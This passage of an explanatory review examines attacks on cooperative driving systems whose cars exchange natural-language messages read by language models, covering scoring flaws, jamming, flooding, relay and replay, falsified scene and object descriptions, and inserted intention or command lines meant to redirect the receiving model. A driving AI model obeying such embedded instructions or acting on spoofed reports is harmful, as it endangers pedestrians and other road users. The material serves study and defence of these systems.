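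How far a score must fall to be "clearly" below another depends on how much the results vary. Suppose scores on individual routes have a standard deviation of 30 points and each of the 32 scenarios supplies one independent result. The average would then have a standard error of 30/√32, or about 5.3 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The 21-point gap between the baselines would be hard to attribute to chance, but a five-point gap between two attacks could easily be noise. Using the same scenarios in both conditions should reduce the error somewhat. The four cars in a scenario provide less information than four separate tests, since one car's crash can block the others.

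In three of the LangCoop experiments, cars that ran on GPT-4o-mini and received no messages completed between 29% and 70% of their routes, depending on the experiment. The results may differ partly because the other car sometimes ran on a different model.

### What a single score hides

A car that stops safely halfway along its route gets a driving score of 0.50, the same as a car that hits a pedestrian and then completes the route. If the first car also incurs a timeout, its score falls to 0.35, below that of the car that hit someone. An attack that stops traffic can therefore lower the score as much as one that causes injuries.

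Liu and colleagues report a real pair of this kind. Their own system without any sharing scored 33.81, completing 89.74% of its routes with an infraction score of 0.37. LAV, an earlier system for a single car, scored 38.27, completing 55.07% of its routes with an infraction score of 0.64. LAV's rate of collisions with vehicles was more than twice as high, at 3.97 against 1.71, so its better infraction score does not mean that it was safer around other traffic. A car that covers less distance has fewer opportunities to accumulate penalties.

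On a long route, a car can even lose points by continuing. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of weaknesses in closed-loop driving systems, points out that the driving score can fall as route completion rises, although the car commits infractions at a constant rate. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that driving systems often benefited from stopping early for this reason. CARLA's public leaderboard has since replaced the multiplied factors with another formula:

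P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

P replaces the infraction score, n is the number of infractions of each type, and c is that type's coefficient. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of safety tests that uses this formula, sets the coefficients at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a fixed object. The table applies both formulas to a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 3 km route.

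| The car stops after | Vehicle collisions | Score with multiplied factors | Score with the newer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| 2 km | 2 | 0.240 | 0.278 |
| 3 km | 3 | 0.216 | 0.323 |

With multiplied factors, the car in this example scores highest by stopping after 2 km, but with the newer formula it always scores higher by finishing. The two formulas give nearly the same result for a single collision, so the difference matters mainly on long routes or for cars that crash often. An attack that makes a crash-prone car stop early may therefore look less harmful in SafeCoop's score than in the newer one.

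Collisions per kilometre help to distinguish stopping from crashing but, like the driving score, count a scrape at walking pace the same as an impact at full speed. The rate also depends on the averaging method. *TransFuser* divides total infractions by total kilometres driven. If the rates of individual routes were averaged instead, a car that crashed after 100 metres and went no further would contribute a rate of 10 per kilometre, which could dominate the result. SafeCoop defines its rates only as occurrences per kilometre, which leaves the averaging method unclear.

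SafeCoop also records elapsed time, which is easy to misread. In the LangCoop tests, cars running on Gemini 2.0 had the shortest time of the six models, 46.5 seconds, and Gao and colleagues suggest that these cars drove more aggressively. But the clock in those tests also stops when a run fails, and these cars completed only 33.7% and 58.0% of their routes, so their time may be short because their runs failed early.

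### Thinking time

SafeCoop's simulator waits for the models to respond, so a model that takes three seconds to answer gets the same score as one that gives the same answer immediately. Elapsed time does not show the delay either, because it is measured in simulated time. On a road, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 42 metres in those three seconds.

Language makes the wait longer because a model generates text one piece at a time, each depending on those before it. In *LACO*, Chen, Wu and Lee (2026) identify this delay as one of two main drawbacks of communicating in language. The other is the information lost when a model compresses its internal state into words. When cars instead shared their internal states directly, delay in CARLA fell notably and the cars still drove well, but a human or another manufacturer's model can't read what the cars share.

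The waiting simulator probably inflates the results of cooperating cars more than those of cars that drive alone. Both have to describe the scene before they act, but a cooperating car also has to receive up to three messages, translate each into its own viewpoint and read the results. If these extra steps took time in the simulation, some of the 21-point advantage could disappear. Delay can also remove the benefit of shared perception. When Liu and colleagues delayed the neural features that cars exchanged, several earlier methods detected objects no better than a single car once the delay exceeded 300 milliseconds.

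It is harder to predict how real delays would change the measured harm. Honest messages would already be somewhat out of date, so delaying them further might destroy less of their value, or might make a barely usable message useless. An attacker could also use false messages or invented vehicles to give the receiving model more text to read, which on a road could make it brake later. SafeCoop's driving score does not include that harm.

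## Blocking, delaying and replaying messages

An attacker can block or delay messages without changing them, so signing the messages does not prevent these attacks. In the SafeCoop tests, each attack removed more than half of the benefit cars gained from honest messages.

### How attackers deny service on V2X radio

A jammer transmits interference on the frequencies that cars use, which usually cuts off communication because nearby receivers cannot decode the messages. In a flooding attack, the attacker sends a very large number of messages, which may be valid in form. These fill the radio channel or keep the receiving computer so busy that genuine messages wait in a queue, which may only slow communication down.

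Cellular V2X (C-V2X), the type related to mobile phone networks, has its own weakness in how cars choose transmission slots. Cars that communicate directly have no base station to assign them slots, so each car listens for a free one and keeps it for its next several messages. If two cars pick the same slot, their transmissions collide until one of them moves to another. Trkulja, Starobinski and Berry (2020), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on C-V2X Networks*, showed through analysis and simulation that an attacker can cause such collisions on purpose. When few vehicles were around, attackers that worked together did the most damage and crude attackers did the least, but when there were many vehicles, the crude attackers were almost as effective.

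*Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) attributes this to a channel that is crowded before the attack begins. It also summarises two later results, in which Twardokus and Rahbari cut packet delivery to a chosen target by 90% by attacking the radio link, and Tine and colleagues achieved a similar loss by overloading the receiving computer. In the paper's own analysis, flooding reduced the delivery of traffic-signal messages to about 20% when many vehicles used the system.

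According to the same paper, a conventional cooperative car can respond by making a controlled stop or by falling back on ordinary adaptive cruise control, which may let small changes of speed grow as they pass down a line of cars. The decision formula for SafeCoop's cars contains no such fallback.

Changing how cars choose slots reduces the damage somewhat. *Interleaved One-Shot SPS Performance under Smart DoS Attacks in C-V2X Networks* (2024) simulates cars that occasionally send a single message in a different slot, so a collision cannot repeat indefinitely. More messages arrived and the gaps between them shrank, mainly on roads with few vehicles and less on crowded roads, where even a crude attack works well.

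An attacker can also make messages late without destroying any. Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X-Enabled Road Safety*, model an attacker on the newer 5G version of C-V2X. This attacker leaves the slots that other cars already hold alone but reserves many of the free ones, so that a car looking for a new slot has to wait. Let P be the probability that the car finds a free slot in any given millisecond, and let x be the share of usable slots that the attacker takes. The average wait in milliseconds is then:

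1 / ((1 − x) P)

An attacker who takes half the slots doubles the wait, and one who takes 90% makes it ten times as long. Ashik and Hossain measure the harm by the age of information, which is the time since the sender generated the newest message that the receiver holds. In their simulation of motorway traffic, the attack pushed time-sensitive driving applications up to 15% below their target for timely delivery. A more common measure, the share of transmitted packets that receivers decode, hardly changed because it leaves out messages that a car is still waiting to send. An operator who monitored only that share would have missed the delays.

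All these results concern short numerical messages. Ashik and Hossain's simulated cars send 150 bytes at a time, about a twelfth the size of an average LangCoop message. Cars that exchange sentences would therefore probably need more of the channel's capacity and be disrupted more when an attacker occupies it.

### Lost messages in SafeCoop

Gao and colleagues do not simulate the radio attack itself. They reproduce its result by randomly dropping parts of what the cars send. If Lᵢ is the set of messages meant for car i and L̂ᵢ is the set that arrives, then:

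L̂ᵢ ⊊ Lᵢ

When messages are lost, a car receives only part of what was sent to it, or nothing. In complete loss, communication between a particular pair of cars fails entirely, though each may still receive messages from other cars. In partial loss, only some components of a message go missing. A car might learn that its neighbour intends to slow down but not that a pedestrian is the reason. It might also receive a description of the pedestrian without the metadata needed to locate them.

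The table compares connection disruption, and relay and replay attacks, with the two baselines.

| Measure | Honest messages | No messages | Connection disruption | Relay and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 55.94 | 34.72 | 39.60 | 42.30 |
| Route completion | 72.07% | 55.71% | 58.02% | 58.08% |
| Collisions with pedestrians per km | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.51 | 1.04 | 1.49 | 0.58 |
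| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Connection disruption lowered the driving score by 16.34 points, which is 77% of the gain from honest messages. The score stayed about five points above that of cars without messages, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The collision rates are harder to explain, because cars that lost some of their messages crashed more often than cars that never communicated, despite having a higher driving score. They hit other vehicles 43% more often per kilometre and pedestrians 35% more often, but hit fixed objects less often. The three rates add up to 2.85 collisions per kilometre, against 2.44 for cars that never communicated.

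The way the score combines collisions may partly explain this. Each collision between vehicles multiplies a route's infraction score by 0.60. If five routes of equal length have one collision each, the average infraction score is 0.60. If all five collisions happen on one route, that route scores 0.60⁵, or about 0.08, the other four score 1, and the average is 0.82. The number of collisions per kilometre is the same in both cases. Random message loss could plausibly have produced a few runs with many collisions among many ordinary ones, and fewer timeouts would also have raised the score.

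### How losing some messages could be worse than having none

Unlike a car that never receives messages and has to find every hazard with its own cameras, a car that usually receives warnings may treat silence as a sign that the road is clear. Losing only part of a message makes this mistake easier to make, because the remaining text can still read like a complete report. For example, if the description of the scene arrives without the sentence about a cyclist, nothing in the text shows that the sentence is missing.

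Coordination can also become one-sided when only some messages arrive. Suppose two cars approach a junction, and the first continues because it has received a message that the second will slow down. The first car's own message is lost, so the second sees a gap and drops its plan to slow down. Without communication, both might have been more cautious. Messages that arrive at one step but not the next could also make a car switch repeatedly between plans, braking and then accelerating in front of the vehicle behind.

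*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one-sided communication directly, though its cars exchange numerical messages and respond by fixed rules. A language model only writes the test scenarios, which run in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, two cars are due to reach a crossing at about the same time. When both had V2X radio, the later car gave way in all ten runs, and their closest distance averaged 12.7 metres. When only one had it, the average fell to 5.6 metres and the cars touched in two of ten runs. Both results were the same when neither had it.

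One-sided communication was useless in this experiment but did no additional harm. This is some evidence against one-sided coordination as the explanation. However, a fixed rule that brakes when warned cannot make a car drive more boldly when no warning arrives. A language model can draw conclusions from what its neighbours leave out, so the result may not carry over to SafeCoop's cars.

Separate figures for complete and partial message loss would help decide between these explanations. If what still gets through misleads the cars, partial loss should cause more collisions than complete loss. Gao and colleagues report one combined figure, so chance also remains a possible explanation, since a few bad runs can raise a collision rate considerably.

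The modest advantage in driving score does not prove that the surviving messages were useful either. In a control experiment, Gao and colleagues gave cars without partners 4,096 meaningless characters to read, and their score rose from 34.72 to 40.02. They suspect that more text gives the model more computation before it acts. Cars can therefore reach the 39.60 scored under connection disruption without any information from others.

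A missing message is most clearly harmful when the receiver cannot see the hazard. Wu and colleagues simulated three cars in a line. The third was too far from the first to receive its radio messages and could not see past the second. The first car braked hard. When the second car passed on the warning, the third braked 1.49 seconds after the first and avoided a collision in all ten runs. When the second car did not pass it on, the third braked only when it could see the danger, after 3.52 seconds, and crashed in seven runs. The experiment had no attacker, but a jammer that blocked the second car's warning would leave the third in the same position.

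### Old messages in place of new ones

To simulate attacks on timing, Gao and colleagues keep a buffer of everything that each car has sent. At time t, the buffer for the sending car j contains all its messages from the first to the current one:

Bⱼᵗ = {lⱼ¹, lⱼ², …, lⱼᵗ}

The attacker picks an earlier message from time t′, where t′ < t. In a relay attack, only that message arrives:

l̂ⱼ = lⱼᵗ′

In a replay attack, both do:

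l̂ⱼ = {lⱼᵗ′, lⱼᵗ}

An attacker can make a true report false by delaying or replaying it, without changing its content. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second, or about 69 metres in five seconds. Suppose the sender is driving at that speed 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and the attacker delivers a message from five seconds ago. The metadata then places the sender 69 metres behind its real position, and so 39 metres behind the ego vehicle. The text may also say that the road is clear and the sender will maintain its speed, although the sender may now be braking for someone who has just stepped into the road.

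Delay does the most damage to reports about moving objects and to statements of intent. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 7 metres during a five-second delay, enough to cross two lanes. A delayed message still gives the correct position of a parked lorry, because the sentence describes where the lorry was relative to the sender and the metadata gives the sender's position at that same moment.

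A replay attack can mislead the receiver even though the current message still arrives. The model has to work out whether to use the old report or the current one, and it may also conclude that they come from two different cars. Gao and colleagues give the example of a car that receives a current trajectory and an older, conflicting one, and plans the wrong manoeuvre as a result.

### Why a language model may not recognise an old message

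Unless a message includes the time the sender wrote it, the receiving model can only infer its age from the content. A message that was accurate five seconds ago is still fluent and plausible, and it contains no invented object that a camera could contradict.

To make such an inference, the model would have to recall the sender's previous position, estimate how far the car should have travelled since then and compare the estimate with the new report. In SafeCoop's decision formula, the action module receives a history of the ego vehicle's own observations but only the current messages from others, so it has no earlier message from the sender to compare. Even with one, the model would have to do the calculation while reading several descriptions and choosing an action. Gao and colleagues consider current models weak at reasoning about time, and they recommend checking time stamps and sequence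 numbers. An ordinary program can check both before the language model reads anything.

A car that lacks these checks may act on old messages with no sign of trouble. In the SafeCoop tests, relay and replay attacks lowered the driving score by 13.64 points to 42.30, which removed 64% of the benefit of honest messages. The score was 2.7 points higher than under connection disruption, but that gap is too small to show which attack is worse.

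Under relay and replay attacks, collisions with other vehicles rose only slightly, from 0.51 per kilometre with honest messages to 0.58. Collisions with fixed objects rose much more, from 0.15 to 0.54 per kilometre, and route completion fell by 14 percentage points. Lower route completion accounted for roughly three quarters of the proportional fall in the driving score, and infractions accounted for the rest. These results are consistent with cars stopping or losing their way because the messages no longer match the road, but the published averages do not show why individual runs ended. The averages also combine relay with replay, so the effect of withholding the current message remains unknown.

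### Delayed messages on a real car

Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, studied delay using a real car. Their system exchanges numbers and uses a conventional controller without a language model. An electric car on a 230-metre test lane followed a car that existed only in a traffic simulator. A real roadside unit relayed information about the simulated car to the real one over V2X radio. This method, called vehicle-in-the-loop testing, includes the delays of real equipment and the response of a real car, but a collision damages nothing.

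The attacker in this study floods the network connection of the roadside unit. Genuine messages then queue behind the false traffic and arrive late, with their content and time stamps intact. The researchers first measured such attacks on the equipment, where they caused delays of 100 milliseconds to 2 seconds. They then reproduced these delays under controlled conditions, so that each version of the car's controller faced the same disturbance. They ran 13 attack scenarios, both with two cars and with three.

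In the simplest version, the car in front sends only its current position, speed and acceleration. The following car predicts how the car in front will move by assuming that its acceleration stays the same. If the car in front was speeding up when it sent the message but has since begun to brake, the following car still predicts that it is speeding up.

With intention sharing, the car in front also sends its planned path. Each message contains 32 future points half a second apart, covering 16 seconds. The following car can use this plan while it waits for newer information. In another version, the following car also corrects for delay by comparing the message's time stamp with its own clock and skipping the part of the plan that has already passed. After a two-second delay, it starts four points into the plan and has 14 seconds left. If the plan runs out, it assumes that the car in front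 will stop.

| What the following car uses | Change in speed-tracking error | Change in control effort | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | −9.3% to +92.9% | +12.6% to +101.6% | 7 trials with two cars and 7 with three |
| Planned path | +0.01% to +4.8% | +2.5% to +76.0% | None |
| Planned path, corrected for delay | −14.8% to +1.3% | +9.0% to +109.4% | None |

The percentages compare each version under attack with the same version without an attack, and the ranges cover all the scenarios. Speed-tracking error measures how far the car's speed was from the intended speed. Control effort measures how strongly the car accelerated and braked.

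All versions coped with delays below 100 milliseconds. Beyond that, the car that knew only the current state of the one in front responded late and then overcorrected, and collided frequently once the delay exceeded about one second. Sharing the plan prevented every collision in these tests and used little bandwidth, since the messages were only 272 bytes long. Correcting for the delay brought no obvious further gain. With it, the car often had to brake and accelerate more, and on one measure its average gap to the car in front shrank by up to 21.9%, compared with at most 0.3% without the correction.

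The test conditions favoured intention sharing. The car in front followed a preset speed profile, so its plans were probably much more reliable than those of a car that has to react to traffic. Gupta and colleagues tested only cars driving in a line, with no junctions or lane changes. They warn that sudden emergency manoeuvres, lost messages or inaccurate plans could still cause collisions.

Cars in language-based collaborative driving also share intentions, but much less precisely. "I will slow down for the cyclist" does not specify when the braking will begin, how hard it will be or how long it will last. A receiver cannot skip two seconds of such a sentence, as Gupta and colleagues' controller does by skipping four points. The sentence may still help by preparing the following car for a change, but a message would probably need a numerical plan and a time stamp alongside its text to provide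 the protection measured on the test lane.

### Which communication failures change the outcome

A car can have outdated information without coming to harm. To tell when outdated information does cause harm, Wu and colleagues run each LAST-V2X scenario with two simulated cars that follow the same rules. One acts on the messages it receives, while the other always has accurate information about the road. They attribute an unsafe outcome to communication only if the first car fails and the second does not.

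In 60 of 112 scenes, the car made at least one decision while its information differed from reality, but only one of those scenes ended in a failure that the twin avoided. Counting how often the car had wrong information would therefore exaggerate the danger. Most of the scenes had a healthy radio link, so these results don't give a failure rate under attack.

The paper divides communication failures into three types: information can be detectably stale, with an old time stamp; fresh but wrong, so that it looks current but does not match what is happening on the road; or absent, for instance because an approaching car has no V2X radio. A lost message normally belongs to the first type, since the last message received keeps getting older. But if a jammer is already active when two cars come into range, the receiver has no earlier message from the other car, so the information is absent, as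 if that car had no radio.

The safety applications in LAST-V2X detect old information by subtracting the time stamp from the current time. Each has a limit, or age budget. Warnings of a collision or emergency braking ahead allow 0.3 seconds, warnings about crossing traffic allow 0.5 seconds, and information about traffic signals may be up to 1 second old. If the normal delay is L, the interval between messages is T, and k messages in a row go missing, the age of the last one reaches at least:

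kT + L

With ten messages per second and a normal delay of 0.01 seconds, three missing messages raise the age of the latest data to 0.31 seconds, just beyond the strictest limit. The application can then detect that its data is too old to rely on and switch to a safe response. A message delivered five seconds late would exceed every limit.

Wu and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios with communication faults, some of them deliberately weak or badly timed. At first, communication caused a failure in only seven. Most missing, delayed or old messages did no damage because the applications detected or tolerated them. Incorrect information that looked valid was more likely to change how the car drove. The number of failures rose to 32 after a program searched for more dangerous variants and a language model revised the scenarios. That is the number of scenarios that small changes could make dangerous,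 not a measure of how often faults lead to accidents. Much of the search ran in a simplified simulator instead of CARLA.

The age limits explain much of the tolerance for late messages. The cars in SafeCoop have no comparable rule in their decision formula, so in practice they treat an outdated message as current. A relay attack that would trigger a safe response in one of Wu and colleagues' applications could therefore mislead them.

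*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on vehicles that exchange conventional numerical messages, with message security switched off. Of the 1,870 vehicles, 374 were attackers and 150 could change speed in response to messages they received. Replayed and outdated messages influenced the speed of 58 of these 150 vehicles, but there were 61 collisions, compared with 66 without an attack. There were 65 collisions with flooding, even though the attackers sent about twice as many messages as in most other attacks. No vehicle in either test was acting on an attacker's message when it collided.

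Gaber and colleagues caution that a lower collision total is not evidence of greater safety. They used a single traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, and fewer than one vehicle in ten responded to messages, so a difference of five collisions means little. Their flooding attack increased the number of messages cars received, but the radio network kept delivering them. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a channel is so full that genuine warnings no longer get through.

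## Falsifying what a message says

Only an insider can spoof the content of messages in a network that signs them. In SafeCoop, Gao and colleagues use a language model to write much of the false text. The text has to mislead the receiving car but be plausible enough in the situation that a simple consistency check would miss it.

### False facts and commands

False text can misinform the driving model about the road, or it can tell the model what to do.

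If a message falsely reports a pedestrian behind a parked van and the car brakes, the model has responded sensibly to false information. A more capable model would probably brake too. The car needs other evidence, such as a camera image or another car's report, to detect the false report. A command to speed up is neither true nor false, so no camera image can contradict it. The car is safe from such a command only if its model treats text from other cars as claims about the road and never as instructions.

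A conventional status message can misinform a car, but it has no field for an order. A natural-language message can include both a statement about the sender, such as "I will slow down", and an instruction to the receiver, such as "slow down", and the action module receives both as text. Some sentences combine a claim with an instruction, as when a false hazard report ends by recommending an emergency manoeuvre.

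### The scene

The scene description covers general conditions such as the weather. The SafeCoop paper gives the example of an attacker changing fog to clear weather. The receiving model uses the description to judge how cautiously to drive, so the car may fail to slow down or leave too short a gap. The car's own camera can reveal the error if the fog has already reached the car, but not if the fog is beyond the next bend.

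The attack that Gao and colleagues describe in most detail instead invents a danger. A language model is given a description of the scene and generates a plausible sudden emergency. The receiving car may then brake hard or swerve. Either can cause an accident on a road that was safe, because the car behind may be too close to stop or the next lane may be occupied.

### The objects

An attacker can leave a real object out of the description, invent one in the receiver's blind spot, misdescribe one or misreport its position. SafeCoop's attacker has a language model shift every object in a description 50 metres north and 30 metres west without changing the rest of the wording.

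If a falsified message shifts every object 50 metres forward and 30 metres to the left, as seen from a receiving car heading north, a pedestrian 25 metres ahead of the car appears 75 metres ahead and 30 metres to the left, where the car seems to have no need to react to her. A parked van 40 metres behind the car and 30 metres to its right appears 10 metres ahead in the car's own lane, creating a false hazard. Because all the objects move together, their distances from one another remain correct and the description still makes sense as a whole.

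The car may then drive towards the pedestrian without slowing, or brake for an empty road. The camera image contradicts the message if she is in view, but if something hides her, the false message is the only information the car has about her.

### Intentions and instructions

The attacker in SafeCoop falsifies the sender's target and intention by placing a line, picked at random from prepared sets, before the honest text. Some lines give permission to break traffic rules, some are too vague to carry out, and others invent a circumstance that seems to justify an unusual manoeuvre. If the model acts on the inserted line, the car might enter a junction when it should wait, or waver between two manoeuvres. The honest intention remains after the inserted line, so the message can contradict itself.

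Another set of lines mentions only the supposed driver's sex, age or race. These lines contain no information about the road and no requests, so any effect on driving would have to come from stereotypes the model learned in training.

An attacker can also lie about its own plans without telling the other car what to do. For example, it could say it will wait at a junction, then drive on after the other car has set off in response, so that the two meet in the middle of the junction. No sensor can check a stated plan when the message arrives.

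### False metadata and true words

The receiving car relies on the sender's metadata to interpret phrases such as "on my right", so an attacker can make a true sentence misleading without changing its words by altering the metadata.

Take the earlier example of a sender that is 20 metres ahead of the receiver, faces the same way, and reports a pedestrian 5 metres ahead of itself and 3 metres to its right. The correct translation places her 25 metres ahead of the receiver and 3 metres to its right. Now suppose that the metadata wrongly gives the sender's heading as towards the receiver's right. In the translation formulas, x = 5, y = −3, a = 20, b = 0 and θ = −90 degrees, so that cos θ = 0 and sin θ = −1:

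x′ = 5 × 0 − (−3) × (−1) + 20 = 17

y′ = 5 × (−1) + (−3) × 0 + 0 = −5

The receiver places the pedestrian 17 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right. This is 8 metres nearer and 2 metres further to the side than she really is, so the car may brake too early for her or decide that she is clear of its lane. The parsing agent's confidence value does not reflect the mistake, because it measures how precise the sender's wording was, and the wording was exact.

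The size of the error depends on how far the object is from the sender. Let r be that distance and δ the error in the heading. The object's calculated position then moves by:

2r sin(δ/2)

In the example, r is about 5.8 metres and δ is 90 degrees, so the pedestrian's computed position shifts by about 8.2 metres. An error of 5 degrees would shift it by half a metre, but would shift an object 50 metres from the sender by about 4.4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. An error in the sender's position shifts every object by the same amount, regardless of distance. The translation does not use the sender's speed, but a false speed can mislead the receiver about where the sender is going.

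The 90-degree error only illustrates the mechanism. In SafeCoop, the attack adds small random errors to values such as position, speed and heading. They follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, in which small errors are common and large ones rare:

x̂ = x + N(0, σ²)

Here x is the true value, x̂ is the value the receiver gets, and σ sets the typical size of the error. Gao and colleagues chose small, smooth errors because a detector that looks for implausible values would miss them.

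### What content spoofing did to SafeCoop's cars

| Measure | Honest messages | No messages | Content spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 55.94 | 34.72 | 30.31 |
| Route completion | 72.07% | 55.71% | 42.63% |
| Collisions with pedestrians per km | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
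| Elapsed time in the simulation | 86.78 s | 102.67 s | 90.31 s |

Content spoofing lowered the driving score by 25.6 points, or 46%, leaving the attacked cars 4.4 points below cars that received no messages. A gap that small could be due to chance, so false messages may not be worse than no messages. The control cars that read 4,096 meaningless characters may be a better comparison, since they also had extra text to process. They scored 40.02, nearly ten points more than the attacked cars. If extra text helps a model whatever its content, the false content did more damage than the comparison with no messages suggests.

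About 85% of the proportional fall in the driving score came from cars completing less of their routes, and the rest came from infractions. The rates of collision with pedestrians and vehicles were only slightly higher than with honest messages, but the rate for fixed objects nearly tripled. The attacked cars also drove a shorter distance. If all routes had the same length and the published rates divide total collisions by total distance, these cars had about 0.60 collisions per kilometre of *planned* route, compared with 0.74 with honest messages.

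The elapsed times also suggest that false messages mainly got the cars stuck. The attacked cars spent about as long on the road as cars with honest messages but covered about 40% less of their routes, so they were probably moving slowly or standing still much of the time. Their average infraction score still fell, from about 0.78 to 0.71. This could be due to timeouts and failures to keep a minimum speed, which lower the score even without a collision. A car that stops without reason on a busy road is also dangerous, but the driving score reflects that danger only if something happens to the car itself.

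Gao and colleagues report a single result for content spoofing, with no separate scores for the scene, the objects, the intention and the metadata, so it is unknown which part does the most harm. Invented emergencies would be expected to leave cars stuck, but vague directions or obstacles in the wrong place could have the same effect. Running the same scenarios with one part falsified at a time would show how much harm each does.

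### What one warning is worth

SafeCoop's cars exchange whole descriptions, which makes it hard to tell what any single statement does. *LANTERN* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of one written warning, in tests with no attacker and no conversation between cars. A model that takes images and text drives a single simulated car in CARLA. The model receives a sentence, generated from the simulator's own data, that names an approaching hazard and gives its position as two numbers.

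The tests cover six kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian who emerges from behind a large vehicle or a car that comes the wrong way through a turn. The warning starts before the event and ends when the hazard comes into the car's view. If the car stops early, the simulator still triggers the event after two seconds, so braking cannot cancel the test. The car drives each of 120 routes with and without the warning. It also drives a matching route with no hazard, which shows whether the model brakes whenever a street looks dangerous.

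For each pair of routes, the combined score is:

Score = 100 × G × (0.85Q + 0.15P₀)

Q = 0.40P + 0.35S + 0.25T

P is the share of the hazard route that the car completes, and P₀ is the same share for the hazard-free route. S measures how much distance and time the car kept between itself and the hazard. T measures how early it reacted and how promptly it drove on afterwards. G is 1 if the car passes every safety check and 0 if it fails any, so a single collision reduces the score to zero. SafeCoop's driving score penalises a collision less, so the two scores are not comparable.

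| Warning | Combined score | Collisions | Blocked or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 41.7% | 19.2% |
| Accurate | 75.5 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Random position error of 2 metres | 75.5 | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Reworded | 57.7 | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Starts late | 54.9 | 14.9% | 7.6% |
| Continues for 10 seconds too long | 63.3 | 0% | 29.7% |

The accurate warning more than doubled the score and eliminated the collisions. It helped most when the car could not see the danger. With a hidden pedestrian, the score rose from 8.0 to 88.9. When the car had to give way to crossing traffic, which was often already in view, the score rose only from 62.5 to 66.2. A false message about a hidden hazard would therefore be especially hard for the car to check, in the situations where it relies most on messages.

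The benefit also depended on training. Liu and colleagues had trained the car's model on examples of warnings and suitable responses. Without this training, the model improved only from 32.2 to 43.1 when it received the same warnings. Training a car to respond to true warnings probably makes it respond to false ones too, unless the training also includes warnings it should reject.

### Changing where the hazard is

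One of the LANTERN tests keeps the wording of the warning and adds a random error only to the hazard's stated position. An error of 2 metres left the combined score at 75.5 because a fall in the number of stuck cars offset a rise in collisions from zero to 3.4%, or about four of the 120 routes. The random errors usually left the hazard in roughly the same part of the road. These results do not cover an attacker who chooses the error, for example to move a pedestrian's stated position out of the car's lane.

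A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to that case. They trained a separate version of the model to stop for a warning about a nearby pedestrian but to ignore the same warning if it gave a distant position. They tested it on three frames from roads without any hazard. Without a warning, the model planned to advance between 19 and 26 metres. When the warning placed a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, it planned to advance about 1.6 metres. When the same warning placed her 100 metres ahead, it planned to drive on as before. The plan depended on the stated position, so an attacker could use a false position to make this car stop when no one is there, and could plausibly also make it disregard a real pedestrian. Three frames show that this can happen but are too few to estimate how often it would.

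The model also reacted to unsupported warnings in real images. Liu and colleagues chose 600 frames from recordings of ordinary driving where a hazard of the relevant kind could plausibly have arisen, and added a warning to each. The planned path changed clearly in 94.8% of them. They present this as evidence that the behaviour carries over from simulation to real roads. It also suggests that the model acts on a plausible warning even when nothing in the image confirms it.

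An attacker who can edit messages could also do harm without writing anything false, by making a precise warning vague. When Liu and colleagues made only minor changes to the wording, the warnings worked as well as before. When they removed the position and described the danger only in general terms, the score on those routes fell from 69.3 to 37.5, and half the runs ended in a collision. Checking whether messages are true would not catch this kind of edit.

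The warning that continued for too long had the opposite effect. For those ten seconds it described a danger that had passed, so it was in practice a false warning. The car hit nothing, but the share of routes on which it got stuck rose from 5.8% to 29.7%. Content spoofing in SafeCoop also left routes unfinished while adding few collisions with people or other cars.

### Small errors that all point the same way

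An attacker can push every error in the same direction, so the errors don't partly cancel out over time as random ones do. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies this kind of attack on cars that share neural features instead of sentences. An insider's car alters the features it shares so that the victim sees a real vehicle slightly out of place, by no more than half a metre in any one frame.

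The damage comes from the later stages of the victim's software, which track the vehicle from frame to frame and predict where it will go. Suppose the vehicle's apparent position drifts 5 centimetres towards the victim's lane in each frame, at ten frames per second. After one second the error is only half a metre, but the tracker has calculated a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second. A prediction three seconds ahead then moves the vehicle another 1.5 metres sideways, and the victim may brake for a lane change that is not happening. An attacker can also do the reverse, making a vehicle that is moving into the victim's lane seem to stay out of it.

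In closed-loop simulation, the false lane change caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. Hiding a car's real approach raised the risk of collision in 40%. Earlier defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. Some defences compare the areas that different cars report as occupied, but a slightly displaced car overlaps its true position too much to trigger an alarm. Others compare whole sets of features, but the attack changes only about 50 of some 140,000 locations, so it barely affects the total.

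Zhang and colleagues propose a detector called PoseGuard, which examines only the objects that matter for the victim's next decision. It caught between 58% and 84% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Even a 5% false-alarm rate could be a burden in practice. If that rate applied to each check, a car running ten checks a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Unlike writing a false sentence, this attack requires access to the perception model and precise control over what it detects. A phrase like "just ahead on the left" is too imprecise to convey a shift as small as half a metre, but the metadata are precise enough. An attacker who steadily increased the error in a car's reported heading or position could shift every object in its description without any sudden jump. The random noise in SafeCoop and LANTERN does not test this, so both may underestimate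 what an attacker could do with small false numbers.

### Whether driving models obey inserted commands

Two studies of single cars provide evidence on commands. In both, the altered text is in the model's own prompt and does not come from another vehicle.

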